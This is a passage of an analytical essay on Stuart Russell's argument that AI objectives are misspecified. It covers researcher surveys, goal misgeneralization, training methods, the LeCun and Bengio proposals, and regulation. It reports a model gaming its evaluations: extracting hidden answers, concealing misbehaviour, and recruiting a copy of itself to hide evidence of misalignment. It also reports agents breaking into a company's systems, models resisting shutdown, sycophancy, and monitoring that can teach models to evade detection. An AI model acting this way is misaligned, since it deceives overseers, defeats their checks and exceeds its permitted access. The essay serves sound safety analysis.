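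The 3% figure depends partly on how they divided the categories. They counted advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk and to alignment and control gives 12%, which is an upper limit because an answer could belong to as many as three categories. But the total for misuse also grows when its categories are combined. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Misuse still ranks higher, but as many as one researcher in eight mentioned the first group of concerns, so they are less marginal than the 3% suggests.

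Russell blames badly chosen objectives for problems in some of the other categories, such as bias. A researcher who wrote about biased algorithms or social media might agree with him about the cause, but her answer would not count under alignment. The categories show which harms people worry about, but little about what they think causes them.

The answers suggest that most researchers, unprompted, do not think about the danger as Russell does. He blames the design of the machine, but the most common kind of answer was that the fault lies with users. One respondent wrote that they were not worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue, like HAL 9000 or Skynet, but about people deploying much more stupid AI for their own benefit. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked directly, however, two-thirds agreed that those who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects in the world.

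The UCL figure and the AI Impacts figure can both be right, because the UCL respondents named their own concerns while the AI Impacts respondents assessed Russell's argument after reading it. The 54% in 2023 suggests that many researchers find the argument credible once they have read it, but it doesn't show how often they think about it or whether they will act on it. The UCL answers suggest that few of them think of it unprompted.

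The UCL survey has weaknesses of its own. Its response rate was 7.6%, about half that of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and it offered no reward. Respondents could name only their greatest worry, so someone who ranked alignment a close second would not be counted as worried about it. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable were also more likely to mention existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%). The fears researchers name unprompted thus depend partly on what they expect AI to become, and the Midas argument alone does little to change those expectations.

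Surveys that offer a list of dangers give results between these two. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 46% of respondents thought that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, according to Portfolio, but 83% thought so about false information. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of risk most concerned them for the years up to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular answer, and 23.5% chose concentration of power, which came next. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a similar order from an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, in which malicious use and structural effects came ahead of misalignment. That poll is too small to show whether this year's incidents with AI agents have changed many researchers' views.

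### What researchers liked reading

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and Collin Burns compared Russell's essay with other introductions to the subject. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), they gave eight pieces to about 28 authors from machine-learning conferences, who rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The combined ratings produced this order:

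1. Jacob Steinhardt's series "More Is Different for AI"
2. a talk by Gates about what AI researchers think of the risks
3. an essay by Sam Bowman, a language-model researcher, urging his colleagues to engage with safety
4. a discussion of common arguments about alignment by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI
5. Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"
6. a talk by Paul Christiano on current work in alignment
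7. an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard with deep learning
8. a talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI

Gates and Burns concluded that these researchers preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical ones. Russell's essay placed in the middle, which fits this conclusion, since he uses the language of utility functions but writes little about how people train neural networks. Pieces by Steinhardt, Bowman and Schulman, who all worked on deep learning, did better. This result would make sense if deep-learning researchers respected Russell but saw him as belonging to another school.

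The pilot can't establish that, however. With 28 readers, a few different opinions could have changed the ranking. The readers knew who had written each piece, so nobody can separate the effect of Steinhardt's reputation from that of his arguments. They also read the pieces in the same order, and may have been more tired or better informed by the time they reached the later ones. Russell's essay was the oldest of the eight and was written for an online discussion, while Bowman was addressing his own colleagues. One of the pieces was by Gates, who also helped run the comparison.

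The ratings also measure things other than persuasion. A researcher can enjoy an essay because she already agreed with it, or dislike one that later changes her mind. Even her agreement with the text is hard to interpret, because the pilot had no comparison group of similar researchers who had read nothing.

### Interviews with 97 researchers

Gates also interviewed 97 AI researchers in 2022, nearly all of them authors at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Shermohammed and Gates (2023) analysed the conversations in *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers*. Unlike the AI Impacts survey, the interviews covered the two halves of Russell's argument separately. Gates first presented the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and then the claim that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

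The researchers disagreed about both claims. Those who rejected the first often said that normal AI development would solve the problem, that people have trouble aligning with one another too, or that developers would test their systems and catch the faults. Those who rejected the second mostly thought that designers would choose a better objective or that someone would be watching. LeCun had given much the same reasons in 2019, so his position was not unusual. The survey's majority might also have been smaller if respondents had read these objections alongside Russell's passage.

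The interviews also help explain why people who find the problem important don't work on it. Of the 55 researchers who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of these said they would need to learn more first, or need a specific research question or some incentive. Some of the others said the problem wasn't theirs to solve because they had different skills and priorities, and some wanted to see examples of it in current systems.

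About five or six months later, 51% of the participants Gates followed up with said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is better evidence of persuasion than anything in the surveys, but participants were reporting on themselves to the project that had interviewed them. They had also had a long personal conversation in which they could raise objections and hear replies. The effect can't be attributed to Russell's framing in particular, because Gates discussed several arguments and could adapt the discussion to each person.

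In *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk?* (2025), Severin Field reported on a survey of how well 111 AI experts knew these arguments. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the coffee robot, even though 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This fits Russell's suspicion that most deep-learning researchers did not know his argument, although some experts may know the idea but not the term.

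Field found that experts fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. The least concerned experts also knew the fewest of the safety concepts he asked about. He infers that better explanations would help. They might, but concern could also lead to knowledge, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in 2023, when respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates of it.

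### Which explanations fit

The evidence supports some of the six features expected to make Russell's framing suit researchers more than others. The strongest support is for his decision to leave beliefs about consciousness and malice out of the argument. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. A similar share of respondents called Russell's problem at least very important. AI Impacts may not have asked the same people both questions, but the results are easier to reconcile if many researchers see his argument as different from the popular fears. The passage they read begins by setting consciousness aside.

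Gates's interviews also give some support to Russell's use of current systems and to the idea that researchers want a problem to work on, since interviewees asked for both. But the interviews don't show that Russell gave researchers what they wanted. The survey passage mentions neither a current system nor a research problem, and a majority still accepted its importance. If these features matter, they may do more to get people to change their work than to get them to agree.

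Participants in the pilot preferred technical writing, which weakly supports Russell's use of familiar mathematics. The effect of his authority as the author of the textbook is harder to assess, because both the survey and the pilot named him. Nobody has tested his comparison with bridges. The UCL respondents were willing to hold developers responsible, which is consistent with the comparison. So is a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of artificial general intelligence. But researchers could hold both views without having heard Russell call uncontrollable AI bad engineering.

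A proper test would randomly assign conference authors to five groups. Four would each read a different short text about the same danger, matched for length and difficulty, and the fifth would read nothing. One text would present the danger as a flaw in how the field defines AI, one as the arrival of a superior intelligence, one as a set of engineering accidents and one as an ethical failing. Half the readers of each text would see Russell's name on it, and the rest would see no name. Detecting a ten-point difference between groups, such as 54% versus 44% agreement, would take about 390 people per group, or 1,950 in all. AI Impacts recruited more than that in 2023.

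The researchers would ask about misspecification and self-preservation separately, then show everyone LeCun's objections and ask again. A month later, before mentioning the texts, they would ask all five groups the UCL question about the greatest worry. They could also let each participant choose a place at one of several workshops, only one of them on unknown objectives. If the text about the field's definition won the most agreement on the first day but made no difference to the later worries or the choice of workshop, Russell's framing would be good at persuading researchers to agree with him but would change what they do no more than the other framings.

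## Whether the diagnosis fits language models

The passage in the AI Impacts surveys describes a machine with a utility function that people presumably wrote. Nobody writes one for a language model such as ChatGPT. Its developers train a neural network in stages, each with a different objective, and release the resulting network. Russell's diagnosis could therefore apply to how developers train these models but not to the models themselves.

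### Three stages of training

Developers first collect a vast amount of text, most of it written by people, and train a network to predict it by giving a high probability to each successive token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. If a text reads "take me to the airport", a network that gave "airport" a probability of 0.5 after the first four words has a loss of about 0.69 on that word, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11.

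The developers choose this loss and keep it fixed, as in the standard model. But the loss doesn't specify what the world should be like. A network lowers it by imitating the text, whether the text is a recipe or a threat. The released model doesn't pursue a low loss. Nobody calculates its loss while it answers questions, and steering a conversation toward predictable words would not benefit it.

The next stage uses feedback. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss how it works: the model produces many outputs, people rate them, and training adjusts the network to favour the outputs that people liked. People can't rate every answer, so developers usually train another network, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. In a common version, raters choose between two answers, A and B, and the reward model gives the answers scores r_A and r_B. The predicted probability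 that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so a lead of two points means a chance of about 88%. Developers can also have another language model do the rating, following principles that they have written.

No single person sets this objective, because the company writes the guidelines, the raters interpret them, and the reward model adds its own errors. The objective differs from what people want whenever the answer that pleases a rater isn't the best one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which can encourage vulnerable people in dangerous beliefs or plans. Sycophancy is an ordinary King Midas problem, but it is harder to tell whether the released model pursues approval or has only picked up a habit of agreeing. Testing the model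 with a user who plainly enjoys being contradicted would help settle this, because a model that sought her approval would start contradicting her.

Developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. The computer runs a program or verifies a mathematical proof, and the model earns a reward if the output passes. Whoever writes the check sets the objective, which is exact but covers only what the check examines. Suppose a programmer wants code that sorts any list but tests it on only three. Code that sorts correctly earns a reward of 1, and so does code that just stores the answers for those three lists.

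After release, a language model receives instructions from its users. An instruction is an objective in a much looser sense, since the user can leave most of it unsaid and change it in her next message. The standard model describes each stage of training well, but it describes the released language model only if training has left it with a goal that it treats as settled. That goal may not match any of the objectives its developers used.

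### The coin at the end of the level

In the King Midas argument, the danger comes from a mistake in the objective people write down. Some safety researchers think that a machine could be dangerous even if its training objective were exactly right, because it might learn to pursue something else.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported the first experiments to show this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which they presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched what the researchers wanted. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still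 got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They formally define it as occurring when an agent earns little reward in new conditions and its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a policy with no goal. An agent that just fell into the first pit would not meet this definition.

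The reward could not have prevented the failure, because heading for the coin and heading right both earned 10 points in every training level. If the coin were instead placed randomly in 2% of levels, and an agent running right hit it by accident in half of those, that agent would average 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9 points, compared with 10 for an agent that seeks the coin. That difference is tiny, but when Langosco and colleagues randomized the coin's position in 2% of the training levels, their agents became much better at pursuing it.

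Others have repeated the experiment. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reported that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. The standard agent did not seek the coin and kept running past it. The paper also reported that an agent trained with the researchers' own method generalized correctly, although that agent received no information about rewards in the new levels.

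In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned nothing. It had come to treat a means as an end, a possibility LeCun overlooked in his first reply about the coffee robot.

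These were small networks playing simple games, and the researchers had deliberately put the coin by the wall. More varied training largely fixed the problem. Developers of language models can vary their training too, but they can't easily remove a coincidence they haven't noticed.

Goal misgeneralization shows that a correct objective is not enough, which is a serious gap in the King Midas argument but a smaller problem for Russell's remedy. The CoinRun agent behaved as if its goal were settled, though nothing in its training had settled whether that goal was the coin or the wall. An agent that still considered both equally likely would have a reason to ask which one people meant, as a machine in an assistance game does. Langosco and colleagues compare this ambiguity to the one in inverse reinforcement learning, where several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ordinary training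 does not ensure that a network will account for more than one of them.

### What reward does to a network

Turner's objection, that a trained system need not pursue its reward at all, goes further than the coin experiment.

The arithmetic of training supports him. Suppose a model gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each, writes the first one and receives a reward of 1. A basic reinforcement-learning method, with a step size of 1, raises the model's internal score for that answer by 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and lowers the other score by the same amount, so the first answer's probability rises to about 0.73. If the reward had been 0, neither score would have changed. The reward is a multiplier in this calculation, and the model may never observe it. The update also doesn't distinguish between the ways the model could have reached its answer, so if the model guessed, training strengthens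 the guessing.

Turner could agree that Russell's chess program, which was rewarded for each loss, would lose every game, and still ask whether it was trying to lose or had only learned many bad moves. If someone changed the rules, a program that was trying to lose would adapt, but one that had only learned bad moves might start winning.

Turner's argument shows that a trained system need not seek reward, but it still might. A language model's training data includes a great deal of text about how people train and test language models. The model could use this to work out what earns a high score and aim for that directly, and further training would strengthen the habit whenever it raised the score.

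### Goals that nobody specified

Russell described language models differently from the machines in *Human Compatible*. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, he wrote that developers train them to imitate humans, not to achieve specific objectives. He expected this to give them human-like objectives, though "we cannot determine what those are".

This changes the diagnosis substantially, because nobody would have chosen the goals that Russell suspects language models of absorbing, whereas Midas chose his wish and the designers of the coffee robot wrote down its only goal. But in May 2023, CNN (2023) quoted Russell as saying that nobody knows whether the models have learned internal goals, or what those goals might be. Two months later, in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Russell (2023) said that the models' internal principles of operation are unknown, and that this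 causes severe problems for safety and regulation.

In an April 2023 talk, transcribed on the blog New Savanna (2023), Russell explained why human goals would be dangerous in a machine. Some goals are good for everyone no matter who achieves them. Others, which he called indexical, depend on who holds them. If Russell likes coffee in the morning, he wants a robot to learn this and make him a cup, not drink it. Becoming ruler of the universe is a very different goal for a robot than for Russell. People have many indexical goals, and he thought a system that adopted them would become more dangerous as it became more capable. He concluded that imitating people is not the same as being aligned with them.

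One reasonable objection is that a network that learns to predict millions of writers has to imitate people with opposite goals, so it needn't adopt any of those goals, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer. Feedback then trains the model to play one helpful character most of the time. Russell's "one expects" is about as strong as his claim should be. The objection is less reassuring, though, because developers can't say which character the model will play in conditions that its training didn't cover.

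The evidence of self-preservation in current models doesn't show whether Russell's diagnosis fits them. Bengio and colleagues cite work by Schlatter and others on models that resist being shut down before they have completed their objectives. Such a model might be imitating people, who generally don't want to die, or it might be reasoning like the coffee robot, that it can't finish the job if someone switches it off. An experimenter could separate these explanations by trying to shut the model down again after it had finished. A model that had resisted only to complete its task would no longer have a reason to resist.

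Russell also doubted that language models would be the machines to worry about most. In a December 2025 interview, reposted under the title *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he was sceptical that chatbots built on them would lead to artificial general intelligence and said "we may have reached pretty much the plateau". Models have continued to improve since then, so he seems to have called the plateau too early. If he was wrong about that, his critique has to apply to language models, and he can't set them aside on the assumption that some other kind of AI will replace them.

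### Loose instructions and strict tests

Another difficulty for Russell is that language models are good at working out what people mean. Given the request that led Conn's household robot to cook the cat, a current chatbot suggests lentils or eggs. The text it learned from is full of evidence about what people do and don't eat, so nobody had to write a rule about cats. The same is true of the colour of the sky and most of the other things Russell said nobody would think to list.

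This weakens the first premise of the King Midas argument, that any objective people write down will leave out things they care about. The model can fill in what the instruction still leaves out. On this point, Melanie Mitchell's objection about common sense has largely proved correct for language models.

But the models don't always act on what they have understood. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. Researchers call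 this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

The cheating made the model's abilities almost impossible to measure. METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimated the length of task that it completes half the time. The estimate depended mostly on what METR did with the cheating:

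| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows how the figures can differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at very long tasks, of which three succeed honestly, four succeed by cheating and three fail. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 70% if the tester counts them as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the tester's decision can determine whether these tasks fall within the horizon or beyond it. METR does not regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement.

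Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for most of this. A model has to understand a test well to find the hidden answers, and METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation it was in and tended to conceal misbehaviour. In one incident that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment, which it would have had no reason to do if it had simply misread its instructions. Some of the cheating may still have come from unclear instructions, since METR thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often models cheat.

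The most natural explanation is that the King Midas problem now arises in training rather than in the user's request. The model understands that the user wants working code, but its training rewarded it for passing tests, and code that fools a test gets the same reward as code that works. This would fit Russell's view that misspecification gets worse as machines become more capable, since a weak model can't find the hidden source code. But this is only an inference, because METR examined the finished model and did not trace the cheating to any stage of its training. METR's results also can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was seeking a high score or repeating habits that had earned rewards, a distinction Turner insists on.

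Cheating on a coding test harms nobody directly, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, taking this as a sign that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It credited OpenAI for not training the model to produce more acceptable-looking reasoning, since that could teach the model to hide its intentions. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report, though METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

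METR would become more worried if future models showed far fewer of these faults, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. This is a problem for the common reply, made by LeCun and many of the researchers Gates interviewed, that developers will notice bad behaviour and correct it. Developers did notice it here, but if they correct a model by penalizing the cheating they detect, the penalty won't distinguish undetected cheating from honest work.

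### LeCun and Bengio draw opposite conclusions

In February 2026, Bengio told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goals, since goals could give them dangerous drives. He proposed modeling them on idealized human scientists. In a reply reproduced in the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun disagreed with the whole premise because he thought no system could do anything useful without an objective.

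LeCun agreed that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but he thought this was "precisely because they don't have any objectives" and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wanted systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within safety constraints they cannot break. In 2019 he had found it reassuring that trained systems carry out their tasks without regard to an objective, but by 2026 he considered this a defect.

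LeCun now chairs a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. His alternative depends on what he calls a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action. People specify the state they want, and the machine searches for a sequence of actions that leads to it. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces a summary of one such model, V-JEPA 2-AC. Its developers trained it on less than 62 hours of robot video, and robot arms in two laboratories then used it to pick up and place objects, guided by a picture of the desired result.

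LeCun's approach is a good answer to goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent went wrong because its goal was whatever training had left in the network. LeCun's machine would consult the written objective each time it made a plan, so the objective could not turn into something else during training. But the machine would still search for the best way to reach a goal that people have specified, which is what Russell means by the standard model. Everything the goal and the constraints leave out is still at risk, and the King Midas argument applies to LeCun's proposal better than to any existing chatbot. The guarantee also fails if the world model wrongly predicts that a plan is safe, because the machine would then satisfy its constraints and still do harm.

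Bengio's diagnosis is close to the one Russell gave in 2023. He and his co-authors trace the danger to "learned implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. They think pretraining plausibly teaches models to imitate human drives, and that human feedback makes this worse by rewarding outputs for their effect on the people who judge them. Bengio works on the alternative at LawZero, whose overview *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. The researchers hope to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

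In Bengio's design, a network called the Predictor estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true. Two features are supposed to keep it from acquiring goals:

- The training data separate what someone said from what is the case. If a character in a film script begs not to be switched off, an ordinary language model learns to continue the speech. The Predictor receives the fact that a script contains the speech, and has to explain it like any other fact.
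- Training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers bring about. Suppose it forecast that a bank would fail, and the forecast frightened customers into withdrawing their money. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to make predictions that cause their own fulfilment. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, so the bank's collapse would earn it nothing.

Bengio and colleagues also use the Predictor as a guardrail. Before the system answers, the Predictor estimates the probability of a particular harm if the system answers and if it stays silent. If answering raises the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold, the system stays silent. For example, if answering would raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.01, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, so a system with a threshold of 1 would stay silent.

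LeCun's objection that every useful system needs an objective doesn't fully apply to this proposal. The Predictor has a training objective, which is to match the probabilities that the evidence supports, but it is supposed to have no preference about what happens in the world. A system can be useful without such preferences, just as a weather forecast can be useful even if the forecaster doesn't care whether it rains.

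The King Midas problem reappears in the guardrail, however, because someone must decide which harms the Predictor looks for. The guardrail would miss any harm that nobody thought to ask about, much as parks disappeared from the town's budget. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no finished method for separating speech from fact, though they state what that step must achieve. They also say that their safety theorem covers disasters that would require the Predictor to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

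Bengio and LeCun differ less once people want the Predictor to help a system act. In his introduction to an April 2026 interview, Wiblin reports that Bengio has extended the design and believes the same honest Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Somebody would have to give that agent a goal, and it would act within limits written by people, which is a large part of what LeCun had asked for. Wiblin mentions critics who doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice. They also point out that the most capable models are advancing so quickly, and cost so much to match, that Bengio's alternative may arrive too late to matter.

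## What the framing leaves out, and Russell's turn to regulation

Some dangers would remain even if researchers corrected the error Russell sees in their definition of AI. People can misuse machines on purpose, and competition can lead companies to keep using a design they know is flawed. People also want incompatible things, and a machine that does exactly what its owner wants may give the owner a great deal of power over everyone else.

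### Deliberate misuse

If the person in an assistance game wants to start an epidemic, a machine that understands her well is more dangerous than one that misunderstands her. Russell's first principle refers to human preferences in general, so a machine that followed it would refuse to help, but she could use a machine that didn't. In 2019, Bengio raised the concern that people would deliberately use AI to gain power, and malicious use was the most common worry in the UCL survey.

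Russell accepts that his research doesn't solve the problem of people who deliberately deploy unsafe systems. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) reproduces his written testimony from that July. It lists four lines of research on safe design, including assistance games, and he says that none of them deals with this problem. He cites an experiment with MIT students in which chatbots took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, explain how to make them from synthetic DNA and name suppliers unlikely to screen the orders. The experiment didn't show whether a beginner could act on this information.

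Russell proposes enforcing safety through hardware. He thinks it is essentially impossible to police the spread of software, but only a few factories can make advanced chips, and those chips could be built to run only programs that come with evidence of their safety. At first the evidence could be a digital signature from an authorized producer. Later, each program would come with a mathematical proof of its safety, which the chip could check quickly.

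A signature shows only who approved a program. A proof that the program is safe would be much better, but it would require a precise definition of "safe", and Russell says in the same testimony that nobody knows how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten humanity's existence. He has since told ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, might be capable enough within a year that releasing them would be like arming billions of people.

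### A flaw that nobody can afford to fix

In February 2026, Russell told the news agency AFP that the head of every major AI company wants to disarm but can't do so alone, because investors would fire anyone who tried. Some had said so publicly and others had told him in private, according to ČT24's *Rizika AI vůči lidstvu jsou jasná, ale rozhoduje tlak investorů*. If he is right, persuading every researcher at these companies could still change very little.

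The usual model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names in its headline. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Racing is better for each company whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3 and neither has misunderstood the danger.

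A fine of 2 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for both companies. Racing would then be worth 2 instead of 4 against a company that slowed down, and −1 instead of 1 against one that raced. Engineers could also change the result by finding a safe method as cheap and capable as the current one, because a company that adopted it would lose nothing. Russell's technical programme therefore still matters here, but only if it produces a competitive product. In 2023 he thought developers were unlikely to abandon language models soon, with billions of dollars going into them every month.

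OpenAI has slowed down on its own, at least briefly. Its head, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reported. OpenAI later scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive. In The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell commented, "I think it's about time." Both of OpenAI's decisions followed serious failures, so they don't show that a company could slow down as a precaution.

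Countries have the same problem, and some people argue that American regulation would let China win. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* (September 2026), Russell answered that countries had banned CFCs, the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, because the damage threatened everyone. Losing control of an AI system would also threaten everyone, which is a good reason for rivals to agree on minimum standards. But CFC manufacturers could switch to other refrigerants, while AI companies don't yet have a safe substitute.

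### Whose preferences count

Russell told ERR Novaator that a machine should serve the interests of all humanity, not just its user's. He worries, for example, that people seeking profit will prompt AI agents to steal inside information and trade on it.

Suppose an insider trade would earn the user 100 and cost each of 60 other investors 2. A machine that served only its user would make the trade, while one that added up everyone's gains and losses would refuse, because the others would lose 120. But if there were only 40 other investors, they would lose 80, and the second machine would make the trade too. The law forbids it in both cases. Adding up preferences therefore cannot replace rules about what people may do to one another, unless the machine also gives weight to people's preference for living under such rules.

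*Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review of Russell's book, asks who "we" are when people talk about building machines that do what we want. The reviewer mentions Russell's complaint that voters give a government only about one byte of information every few years. A machine that consulted people constantly would learn far more about them. But elections also let people remove a government, and being consulted by a machine doesn't give them the power to remove it.

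In the comments on the review, one reader asked why only human preferences should count when animals can suffer too. Another replied that people would have to learn from human minds what fairness and compassion mean, but that this doesn't make humans the only ones who matter. Russell's broad definition of preferences includes animals only as far as people care about them, so an animal that nobody cares about gets no weight.

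### Who gains the power

Russell asked the senators how "we" can keep power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves. The question treats people as one group that may lose power to machines. It leaves out the possibility that a few people will use machines to gain power over the rest, which perfectly obedient machines would make easier. Russell does recognize some forms of this danger. In the same testimony, he wrote that recommendation systems have more power over what people read and watch than any dictator in history, and that very large corporations protect them.

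His remedies could also concentrate power. If chips ran only authorized programs, whoever authorized them could decide what everyone's computers were allowed to do. Russell seems to see this. He prefers proofs to licences partly because proofs wouldn't require "potentially restrictive licensing authorities", but somebody would still have to decide what had to be proved about the programs.

Misuse, competition, conflicting preferences and concentrated power would all remain even if every researcher accepted Russell's definition of AI, so it is reasonable to regard them mainly as problems for law and institutions, such as courts, regulators and treaties. Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, took this view when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, calling the risks "a coordination problem, not a knowledge problem" (akrolsmir 2026, a copy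 of the signatory page). That goes too far, because a law can require companies to build safe systems only if someone knows how to build and recognize them. Russell told the senators that his questions were not purely technological.

### Messages that researchers like

A message written for researchers can also leave out its own conclusion. Gates and Burns published a pilot in which technical introductions to AI safety did better than philosophical ones, and readers disagreed about what to do with the result.

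One commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* pointed out that the two least popular pieces, by Cotra and Carlsmith, might be the most direct about existential risk. The commenter thought gentler introductions might persuade more people but lead them to work on topics that matter less for preventing a catastrophe. Another reader noticed that Steinhardt's series, the most popular, barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk. This reader guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy it and carry on as before.

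Others defended the gentle approach, arguing that someone who starts with claims that fit her existing views may work out the implications herself and be more open to the alarming arguments a few months later. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about which of these happens.

The whole conversation alarmed one reader, because choosing arguments that convince people would work just as well for a false conclusion. The reader wanted advocates to discard any argument that would be just as persuasive if it were false. The defender of gentle introductions answered that he had never suggested saying anything untrue, and that he would be happy for people who dismiss the risk to approach him in the same way. His reply is fair as far as individual statements go, but a set of true statements can still mislead if the speaker leaves out the one that listeners would resist most.

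Another commenter objected that the pilot seemed to assume the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work. The commenter suggested that researchers might have understood the arguments and had good reasons to disagree. If so, advocates should find out what those reasons were. Gates replied by pointing to her interviews with researchers, which had covered their reasons for disagreeing.

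Russell is less open than Steinhardt to the charge of hiding his conclusion. His essay in the pilot, "Of Myths and Moonshine", says plainly that a capable machine will try to stay switched on and acquire resources. But the essay is open to the other charge, because it presents the danger as a problem of objectives and gives readers little reason to think about competition or law.

### From a new definition to proof of safety

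Russell had long campaigned against autonomous weapons, but he had addressed his argument about objectives mainly to researchers. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to intervene if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. In its statement for the Senate hearing that July, the institute asked the government directly for the legal means to impose a pause and for licences that depended on proof of safety.

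Russell testified at the same hearing. He compared AI with aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where companies must show that a product meets safety criteria before they can sell it. If a company can't show this, he wrote, "so be it". Since nobody could yet write a complete criterion for AI, he proposed some minimum requirements:

- Companies would need licences, and would have to register their systems and hardware.
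- A company would have to withdraw a system immediately if it copied itself, broke into other computers, defamed real people or gave guidance on biological or chemical weapons.
- Every system would need an effective means of shutting it down, along with any copies it had made.
- A new agency would write further rules as the technology changed.

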